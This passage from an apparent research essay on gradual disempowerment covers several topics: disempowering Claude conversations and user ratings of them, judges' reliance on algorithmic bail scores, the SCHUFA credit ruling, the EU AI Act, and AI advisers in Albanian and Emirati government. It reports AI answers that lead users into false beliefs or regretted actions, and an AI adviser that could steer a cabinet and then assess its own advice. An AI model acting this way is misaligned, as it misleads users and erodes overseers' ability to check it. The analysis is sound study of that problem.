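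Moderate and severe cases seem to have become more common. Their share rose in a sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in topics cannot fully explain the increase. But people who give ratings are not typical users, and they may have become more willing to disclose personal problems. New Claude models also came out at about the same time, and the researchers could not separate these causes.

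Users rated conversations with potential for disempowerment above average. Their ratings of actual harm depended on whether they had noticed it. Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs still scored above average, while those in which people had acted against their values scored well below it, often because the user expressed regret. Developers can therefore use ratings to find harm that users recognize, such as sending a message they regret, but not harm they haven't noticed, such as coming to believe in a false conspiracy theory.

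Users' apparent preference for disempowering answers would be especially worrying if training rewarded such answers. The researchers tested a scoring model of the kind developers use in training, designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common.

*Who's in Charge?* connects these individual cases to gradual disempowerment through teams of people and AI. People will probably compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with AI that works alone. Imagine two firms that advise towns on their budgets. The staff at one write every report themselves, while the staff at the other send out AI drafts almost unchanged and serve five times as many towns. If the drafts favour closing libraries, and the staff would have disagreed on reflection, most towns will receive advice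 that reflects nobody's considered view. The staff sign every report, and the AI has no formal authority in the firm or the towns.

The conversations give little direct support for this link. Competition between teams would matter most at work, but the risk was concentrated elsewhere. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. However, the method may also be poor at finding influence at work. A first screening removed conversations that looked purely technical, and it could easily have removed an exchange in which an agent persuades an analyst to measure yield per hectare.

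## Judges and risk scores

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or less, and participants risked little by following bad advice. American courts offer a longer test with much more at stake. Since the early 2000s, some judges have received advice from simple algorithms on whom to release before trial and whom to send to prison, but have kept full formal authority to decide.

Risk-scoring tools are primitive by today's standards. Most are checklists that add up points for things such as earlier arrests. The main studies of them cover 2000 to 2020 and can't show how a judge would treat a current AI system. But these studies cover well over 150,000 real decisions about people's liberty, and they record both what the judges did and what they said about it.

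### How a score reaches the judge

After police arrest someone in the United States, a judge sets the conditions for that person's release before trial. One common condition is money bail, a sum the defendant has to post to leave jail. In principle, the judge should set the lowest bail that will keep the public safe and bring the defendant back to court.

In Kentucky in 2011, a court employee interviewed each defendant and filled in a checklist worth up to 24 points. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Within 24 hours, the employee described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided in a few minutes. At first, the employee could mention the risk level but had no recommendation to give. In June 2011, a new state law, House Bill 463, added a recommendation to release every defendant at low or moderate risk without money bail. A judge could override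 it by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

A score ranks defendants by risk, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the score can be turned into a recommendation. In Kentucky, 90% of defendants scored low or moderate, whereas judges had released only 32% without money bail before the law. To keep the 32% rate, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at about 4 points instead of 14. The same algorithm could have been used with either cutoff, so whatever real authority the judges lost went largely to the legislators who chose it.

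### The same score with a recommendation

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the Kentucky law to test whether a recommendation has an effect of its own. The formula behind the scores stayed the same, so in most cases the law gave judges a recommendation but no new information about the defendant. Albright compared about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

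The law also required discussion of the risk level, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time, which could explain part of the change. To allow for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label shifted decisions by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9). At the boundary between moderate and high risk, where the recommendation does change, the law raised the rate of lenient decisions by 6.2 points from a base of 16%. Subtracting the most that newly heard labels could have contributed leaves 4.6 points. The recommendation alone therefore made lenient decisions about 30–40% more common for these borderline defendants.

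Albright also looked at defendants who faced only a minor charge and had no risk factors. The label "low risk" can't have surprised judges, yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These figures give a rough value for Oberman's ε, the probability that a person follows advice whatever it is. If judges would have released 31% without money bail anyway, and the recommendation raised this to 46%, it changed 15 of the 69 decisions per hundred that it could have changed, so ε is about 0.22. For the analysts in Anthropic's trial, it was about 0.72. The judges had set bail for years and had habits to rely on, whereas the analysts were new to farming.

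Two other field studies, both cited by Albright, support the same conclusion. In American immigration detention, release rates halved after the agency removed recommendations to release, although it changed its risk predictions at the same time. A 2012 study of sentencing guidelines found that when an arithmetic mistake had made the recommended sentence wrong, the wrong figure still influenced the sentence the judge imposed.

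### Who takes the blame

Albright argues that the recommendation changed judges' decisions, even though it gave them no new information, because it changed who would take the blame. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a harmless defendant is kept in jail, because nobody sees what that defendant would have done. A judge who followed a recommendation to release can point to it if the release goes badly.

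In Albright's model, the judge requires money bail if

P(misconduct if released) × blame for it > P(detention under money bail) × cost of detaining someone

where misconduct means missing court or getting arrested again, and both costs are what the judge personally expects to suffer. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20% and the blame would cost the judge 10, for an expected cost of 2. Money bail would lead to detention half the time, at a cost of 3, for an expected cost of 1.5. The judge requires money. Now the legislature recommends release, and the judge can share the blame with it, so the cost of a bad release falls from 10 to 6. The expected cost of releasing the defendant is then only 1.2, and the judge does so. The judge's estimate of the risk was 20% throughout.

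Albright inferred this mechanism and did not measure it. The data count against the idea that recommendations work only by informing people, but judges may also have felt that a law deserved respect, or preferred not to have to give a reason. In another abstract of the paper, Albright describes recommendations more broadly as changing the cost of certain decisions, which would cover such motives. Some anecdotes support the explanation that judges want to avoid blame. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail decision did not fit the man's risk assessment.

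Elections provide a better test, because they change how much blame a judge can expect while the algorithm stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed in the meantime. The judges' trust in the algorithm is unlikely to have risen and fallen so quickly. But judges who face voters might get tougher on high-risk defendants even without a recommendation, so blame for ignoring the algorithm may explain only part of the change.

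Fear of blame can lead people to follow an AI's advice without being persuaded by it. In the laboratory experiments, people followed an AI because they believed it or had no better answer. But a minister worried about blame might sign an AI's bill even if she is fairly sure her own is better. If the AI's bill fails, she can say she followed the best available advice, but if her own fails, she will have to explain why she ignored that advice. Telling her about the AI's weaknesses, or having her write down her own view first, would not change that calculation. Voters, courts and journalists could, however, end this kind of influence by no longer accepting "the system recommended it" as an excuse.

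### Old habits in Kentucky and Virginia

Even after the law took effect, Kentucky's judges departed from the recommendation for about half of the low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright's data end two years after the reform. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who was the first to study the reform, found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the early changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

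Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing around 2000. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied two of the state's tools in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. One recommended alternatives to prison or jail for the lowest-scoring quarter of eligible nonviolent offenders, and the recommendation appeared as a ticked box on the judge's worksheet. The other applied to sex offenders, and a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%.

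Both tools influenced sentences. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for a recommended alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above a cutoff got sentences about 34% longer than those just below. But judges gave the recommended alternative to fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders who qualified. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

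The judges tended to be more lenient than the tool recommended when defendants were young. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. After Virginia adopted the tool, the probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude from simulations that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. The judges were using their formal authority to pursue an aim that the algorithm's designers had left out. They used that authority less well when they were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

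The sex offender tool could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences fell on average after its introduction, because judges became more lenient towards people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score acted as a "political shield". In interviews, many judges said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. Like Albright, who proposed the same mechanism for a different kind of decision in another state, Stevenson and Doleac offer this explanation as a hypothesis.

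Fear of blame could also lead judges to reject the recommendations. The American Constitution Society's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018) summarises a report in which the same two researchers conclude that risk assessment failed to reduce incarceration meaningfully in Kentucky and Virginia because judges had political reasons to look tough on crime. Being able to blame a checklist apparently mattered to these judges, but not enough to outweigh their other concerns.

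Judges' reliance on the scores seems to have fallen in both states, which is some evidence against the view that reliance on advice builds up with use. In Oberman's model, ε rises unless reliance fades quickly. One likely reason for the fall is that the judges had decided such cases for years without a score and could easily continue to. Also, no one had trained the checklists to be engaging. A generation of judges who had never set bail without a score might behave quite differently, but we can't tell from either state's experience.

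### How good the overrides are

Overriding an algorithm helps only if the person sometimes knows better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether judges do, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Each judge received a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as that the defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness.

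These judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall. The rate was much higher when the algorithm recommended detention:

| Court | What the algorithm or law recommended | Share of recommendations that judges did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, after June 2011 | Release without money bail | About half |
| Virginia, nonviolent offenders | An alternative to prison or jail | More than half |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Release | 12% |
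| Mid-Atlantic city | Detention | 54% |

The last row limits how much fear of blame can explain. Judges are most exposed to blame when they release someone against a recommendation to detain, and these judges did so more often than not. The recommendations still had some influence: release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice switched from release to detention.

To judge the quality of the overrides, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. They could do this because the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 15%. Extending that trend suggests a rate of about 16% if everyone were released. With estimates like this for many different scores,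 the researchers could compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same number of people, so a judge would not count as wrong just for being stricter.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The remaining 10%, roughly six judges, did better than the algorithm. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points.

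The good judges and the others had similar politics, experience and demographics, though fewer of the good judges had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often in similar cases. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The others also overreacted to dramatic events. After one defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk people unconnected to that crime.

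In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior overrules her subordinate only when she is informed. Most of these judges overruled risk scores that were based on better information than they had, or at least on better use of information. Their overrides show that they had real authority, but not that they were checking the advice competently. A low rate of following advice can therefore be as misleading as a high one. The result may not apply to officials with broader aims, because bail law in this city required judges to consider only misconduct. By that standard, leniency toward young defendants in Virginia would have looked like a mistake.

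This evidence suggests that officials do not automatically defer to advice. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on judges who resisted a risk tool, notes that many studies assume without evidence that people rely on such tools uncritically. In practice, judges differ widely in how closely they follow the recommendations.

### Advice from language models

There is little field evidence on whether officials override language models less often than judges overrode checklists, and most of it comes from medicine. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in 16 Kenyan clinics, where a language model advised staff during ordinary consultations. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but it made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of consultations, most often for the wrong medicine. Staff adopted the harmful advice fully or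 partly in 59% of those cases, or about 4.6% of all consultations. Follow-up found no patient who had suffered as a result.

The Kenyan staff therefore rejected 41% of the harmful advice. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 18% of recommendations the city judges overrode, because the 18% covers good and bad advice alike. The staff presumably rejected good advice less often, and good advice was far more common, so their overall override rate could easily have been lower than the judges'. Override rates probably also vary among professionals. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) analyzed four and a half months of clinicians' feedback on a language model built into their health records. It found that information about the context of use substantially improved predictions of whether clinicians would accept an answer. Earlier research on clinical software found that acceptance depends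 on a person's role and specialty, and on how well the tool fits their work.

Judges may override advice less often as language models spread. The six good judges did better than the algorithm because they used facts that it ignored. A language model can read the whole file, including the note about mental illness, which leaves a judge with fewer good grounds for disagreeing. Unlike a checklist, it can also give reasons and cite sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a laboratory study of 46 physicians in which resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35% when the advice came with a supporting citation.

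### Keeping the override in use

Lack of time alone does not stop people from overriding recommendations. Kentucky's judges decided in minutes, and hearings in the mid-Atlantic city generally lasted less than five minutes, yet judges in both places overrode often. It helped that overriding took little effort. Suppose a judge hears 40 cases in a shift and disagrees with seven recommendations. If a few words are enough for each override, all seven take about a minute in total. If each requires a 15-minute written explanation, they take an hour and three quarters, and the judge will skip some of them.

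Evidence from Virginia suggests that judges may follow advice more often when they have to explain departures from it. Judges there had to justify in writing any sentence outside the official guidelines, and about 80% of sentences stayed inside. A recommendation of an alternative to prison only widened the range of acceptable sentences, so judges could ignore it without explanation, and they did so more than half the time. But the guidelines may also have been closer to what judges already wanted.

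Heavy workloads probably harm the quality of review more, particularly when a mistake is buried in paperwork. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court had ruled for the creditor by default because the person sued did not respond. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented the ruling. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount owed, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before the court ruled. Even without misleading advice from an AI, reviewers can evidently approve many rulings they should have questioned.

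Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that uses language models to check a file against a fixed list of legal requirements and cites the relevant pages. They tested it on 66 law students, who had more time and resources than court staff do. For requirements that involved long document searches, the assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. An AI adviser can therefore make human review more substantive by finding grounds for a refusal that a tired clerk would have missed. The experiment with physicians suggests that this depends on the reviewer opening the cited page and not taking the citation itself as proof.

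Accountability can support or discourage overrides, depending on who has to explain which decisions. If only the people who reject advice have to explain themselves, accepting it becomes the safe choice. A court could correct this by also asking judges to justify a random sample of the recommendations they followed. Stevenson and Doleac argue that a risk tool is unlikely to deliver a reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for ignoring it. But that penalty would also make it harder for a judge to reject a bad recommendation. Mild pressure may have little effect. In 2009, Virginia's legislature formally began to consider compliance with the guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint judges, and compliance stayed at about 80%.

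Judges also need feedback, but they learn about only one kind of mistake. They hear when someone they released commits a robbery, but never that someone they detained would have caused no trouble. A judge also can't easily discover that her overrides are no better than chance, since it took three economists and nearly 38,000 cases to work that out. A court with good records could repeat the calculation every year and tell each judge the result. A ministry could not do the same, because it passes too few bills, doesn't assign them to ministers at random, and may wait decades to learn how they turned out.

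Without such feedback, officials who override an algorithm badly give others a reason to take away their right to override it. Angelova and colleagues calculate that the city could substantially reduce misconduct by automating release decisions. They suggest constraining only the least skilled judges, because automating every judge's decisions would lose what the best judges add. A city council that looked only at the average might automate them all anyway, giving the algorithm formal authority over judges who had never deferred to its advice.

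## How courts and governments separate advising from deciding

Bail judges follow some recommendations and reject others, and the decision is legally theirs. In consumer lending, it is less clear who made the decision. A bank that turns down a customer can point to a bad credit score, and the agency that calculated the score can say it only gave advice. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the agency's argument, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it strongly enough.

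### A credit score as a decision

The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, an agency that scores the creditworthiness of people in Germany. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA passed on unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculates scores, but refused to say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered this a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which took no action, and then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA was making decisions.

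Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract with the person requires them, a law with suitable safeguards allows them, or the person explicitly consents. Even where a contract or consent makes the decision lawful, the person can give their side, contest the result, and demand that a human step in.

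Lawyers had long worried about the word "solely", according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the barristers' chambers Cloisters. A company could avoid Article 22 if a clerk who glances at a score and clicks "refuse" counted as human involvement. Europe's data protection authorities had already tried to prevent this with guidelines that require more than a token gesture from the reviewer, who must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

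The CJEU instead located the decision one step earlier, in SCHUFA's calculation, where no human was involved. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating whether somebody is likely to repay a loan. It still had to show that this result significantly affected OQ, since calculating a score does not itself deny anyone a loan. For that it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this finding of fact turns the score into a decision.

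The Court's other argument was that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would have no duty under the GDPR to explain the logic of its score to OQ, because it would not have decided anything. The bank might have that duty, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. By treating the score as a decision, the Court put the duty on the company that has the information. Boardman and Lölfing stress this consequence for credit agencies in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it, as the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

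The ruling therefore attaches legal duties to whoever holds real authority, even when someone else holds formal authority. The bank keeps its formal authority, so it may still lend to someone with a very poor score, and SCHUFA gained no right to stop it.

### What "draws strongly" leaves open

The Court's test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. A bank that refuses nearly every applicant with a low score meets the test, but the Court gave no percentage, so it is unclear whether refusing 70% of them would be enough.

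Even a very high percentage can mislead, for the same reason that uptake does. A bank's staff might read every file and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score, because people with low scores usually have unpaid debts as well. A regulator could measure how much the score matters by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff, as the researchers did with judges. Those applicants have almost the same debts, so if refusals jump from 30% to 90% at the cutoff, the score is causing the jump. If they rise from 58% to 60%, the staff are probably deciding for themselves. This test needs thousands of loan files, which OQ could never have obtained.

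A score can also determine who is refused without determining who is approved. The Wiesbaden court accepted that a bank may refuse a customer with a good score, for example because the customer has no collateral. In that case the score works as a veto: a poor score rules an applicant out, and the bank decides among the rest. Someone looking at all the bank's loans together might see plenty of human judgement and miss the veto.

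SCHUFA's position is also awkward, because whether it has made a decision depends on how much its customers rely on its score. If it sends the same score to ten lenders and only four rely on it heavily, it has made a decision in four cases and given advice in six. SCHUFA may not know which lenders those four are. It could ask its customers to promise that they look at other evidence, but such a promise is easy to make and hard to check.

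The test suits a score, which is a single finished product. An adviser whose influence is spread over a conversation would be harder to identify this way. In the trial with the farming cooperative, the agent had little measurable direct effect on the final recommendation but much more on the choices that led to it. A court that asked whether the analysts drew strongly on the agent's recommendation could easily have answered no.

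### The AI Act's test of influence

The EU's AI Act of 2024 draws a similar line. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and helping judges to research and apply the law. Under Article 6(3), a system on this list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, it must be meant for a narrow procedural task, for improving work that a person has already finished, for spotting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or for preparing an assessment. A system that profiles people can never qualify, so a credit agency could not use this exemption for scores like SCHUFA's, which are profiling.

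The CJEU looked at what lenders did with a score, whereas Article 6(3) mostly concerns what a system is for. The company selling the system makes the first assessment, before anyone has used it. Suppose a company sells courts a tool that summarises case files and describes this as preparation, but a judge with five minutes per case reads only the summaries. The tool may then influence the outcome more than a risk score would, although its purpose hasn't changed. The company has to document its assessment, and regulators can challenge it, but they would need to find out how judges actually work. The Act also requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples, and much will depend on how these treat tools that people rely on more than the maker intended.

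Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard, override or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output automatically or too much. Article 14 mentions this bias particularly for systems that give information or recommendations to people who then decide. The EU's legislators evidently did not think that keeping a human decision-maker was enough protection.

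But awareness helps only a little. A judge who follows a recommendation because it will shield her from blame already knows she is relying on it. The bail judges also showed that being able to override a recommendation doesn't make people good at it. Article 26 may matter more, because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

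None of this applies yet to the uses in Annex III. Those rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, including for credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's guide, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarizes the amendment as later deadlines, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for detecting bias, and more enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office. None of these changes the meaning of material influence. For now, someone in OQ's position has to rely on the GDPR.

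Both laws also leave out AI that drafts legislation or advises a cabinet, and this gap matters a great deal for gradual disempowerment. Article 22 protects people only from decisions about them individually, and Annex III lists neither activity. An AI could write every bill a minister signs, and she could sign them all unread, without triggering either test. There is no case like OQ's about influence at that level, but two governments have given AI systems roles alongside their ministers.

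### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. He promised tenders completely free of corruption. Firstpost reported that responsibility for awarding them would move from the ministries to the AI "step-by-step". If this had happened, Diella would have held something close to formal authority over public contracts.

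The official documents gave Diella much less authority. When President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama on 12 September, Article 2 of the decree made the prime minister responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the AI ministry. The decree naming the 16 ministers a few days later left Diella out, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The Albanian Prime Minister's Office used the same wording as Article 2 in *Albanian Government Council of Ministers*, which lists the virtual ministry among Rama's responsibilities. The German broadcaster DW concluded that he had gained control over an entity that did not legally exist.

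Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest, and whether it would be the programmer, if Diella, Albania's AI minister, made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud. Prime Minister Edi Rama answered that his government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* likewise reports that Diella would not handle procurement alone.

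Since then, Diella's documented work has mostly been what it did before the appointment, when it was an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. In November 2026 it presented a new system of centralised purchasing in a video message. It listed about three million interactions and 160,000 documents on e-Albania as its achievements and described procurement as a task ahead, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, the economy minister also describes the use of AI in procurement as an aim for the autumn of the following year.

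Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes a system in which AI is to analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that bidders don't have to gather their papers every time. Rama also announced a second AI, Gjoni, to work on procurement. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him as saying that, contrary to the original idea, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", and anyone with concerns could check it by hand.

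There is no public record of Diella awarding a contract or changing who won one. That could change once the new system is running. An AI that prepares the documents and rates the risks could in practice determine which bids an official takes seriously, whether or not it keeps the title of minister.

If Diella gains influence, some of it may belong to whoever controls the system, since the people who set the criteria for automated procurement can favour a bidder without meeting them. Moving tenders out of the ministries and into a system for which the prime minister is responsible would centralise power even if the AI were neutral. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that AI could become a black box that concentrates power when the institutions behind it lack integrity. Her concern became more credible when anti-corruption prosecutors put the head and deputy head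 of the agency that built Diella under house arrest, in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. Diella's development was not among the tenders in question, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*.

### The adviser to the Emirati cabinet

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the cabinet from January 2026 and join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would support decisions, analyse them in real time and give technical advice, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*. The announcement gave it no vote. Under the constitution, the cabinet decides by majority and deliberates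 in secret.

Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* describes the system as an advisory member of federal boards since January, but no official account shows what it did there. The government has given more detail about the Cabinet AI Advisor, which it launched on 2 September 2026, though it does not say whether this replaces the earlier system or is part of it. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the new system's 32 specialised AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each subject that comes before the cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and recommend what to do. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the new system links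 new topics to earlier cabinet decisions and presents a final recommendation on each.

Formally, the system still only advises. *Emirati experts* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, cites experts in a state training programme who said the system would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability. They were describing the intention, as it was too soon after the launch for results.

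Several features of the arrangement could nevertheless give the adviser real authority. One is that it covers every subject, and cabinets deal with many. At the September meeting alone, ministers approved the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements and memoranda, alongside policies on schools, medicines, tourism and driverless cars. Discussing each agreement or memorandum for five minutes would have taken nearly six hours. When ministers have no time to study a subject, a clear recommendation from the adviser will often be the only view they have to consider.

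Ministries will also know that the adviser will assess their proposals. Officials who expect a poor rating for an unusual idea may drop it before any minister sees it. The adviser would then have influenced policy without a recommendation on the record. Some of that influence would belong to the people who chose the adviser's "approved set of inputs and sources", much as the Kentucky legislature influenced bail by choosing a cutoff.

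The same system that recommends decisions also follows up on them and on how officials carry them out. This feature worries me most, but it has had little attention. Suppose the adviser recommends merging two agencies, the cabinet agrees, and a year later the ministers want to know whether it worked. If the answer comes mainly from the adviser, they are in a similar position to Christiano's investor, who learns about her charity from the people who chose it. Even if nobody is dishonest, an adviser that judged the merger by cost will probably report on cost and may say little about whether people wait longer for a permit. Independent auditors could fill that gap if ministers kept asking them.

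The September announcement includes a system that may do more than advise. The cabinet approved "a system to issue Cabinet decisions", supported by agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Advisor, to keep work going and make decisions faster. This might mean that software prepares and circulates texts and ministers approve each one between meetings, which would leave all the formal authority with the ministers. It might also mean that some routine decisions take effect unless a minister objects, in which case the ministers would have given some of that authority away. The announcement mentions "a governed framework" but doesn't specify who has to approve what.

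The pressure for speed is growing. In November 2026 the UAE cabinet approved a strategy to use agentic AI in half of all government operations and services, and to cut the time spent developing strategies by at least 50%, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). In the puzzle experiments, people short of time were much worse at replacing a wrong answer with a right one. The strategy would also have AI carry out more of the cabinet's decisions, leaving fewer officials who could object.

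### Comparing the title with the work

| | Diella, Albania | AI adviser, United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Minister | Advisory member, later Cabinet AI Advisor |
| Formal authority | None of its own; the prime minister is responsible for it | None announced; the rules for issuing decisions are unclear |
| Work described officially | Public services online; procurement still to come | A recommendation on every subject before the cabinet |
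| Who decides | Ministers and procurement officials | The cabinet |
| Evidence that it has changed a decision | None published | None published |

Albania gave its AI, Diella, a higher title than the Emirati adviser has. But the Emirati adviser is much better placed to influence a government, because it makes a recommendation on every decision before ministers make it. Diella would need a working procurement system before it could influence even one kind of decision.

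But a well-placed adviser may still have little influence, and the last row of the table is empty for both. The Emirati ministers may read the recommendations and ignore them, as judges in Kentucky did about half the time. They governed without the system until 2026 and presumably still have the staff who used to prepare their papers, so they could easily stop using it. Unlike voters in the imagined parliament's country, however, Emirati voters do not choose the cabinet, so they could not replace it with one that used a different adviser.

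The cabinet deliberates in secret, so outsiders can't count how often it departs from a recommendation, and a count would be ambiguous anyway. The cabinet itself could test how much recommendations influence it. It could choose a tenth of its agenda items at random, have ministers record a provisional decision on each before the recommendation arrives, and see how many they change afterwards and in which direction.
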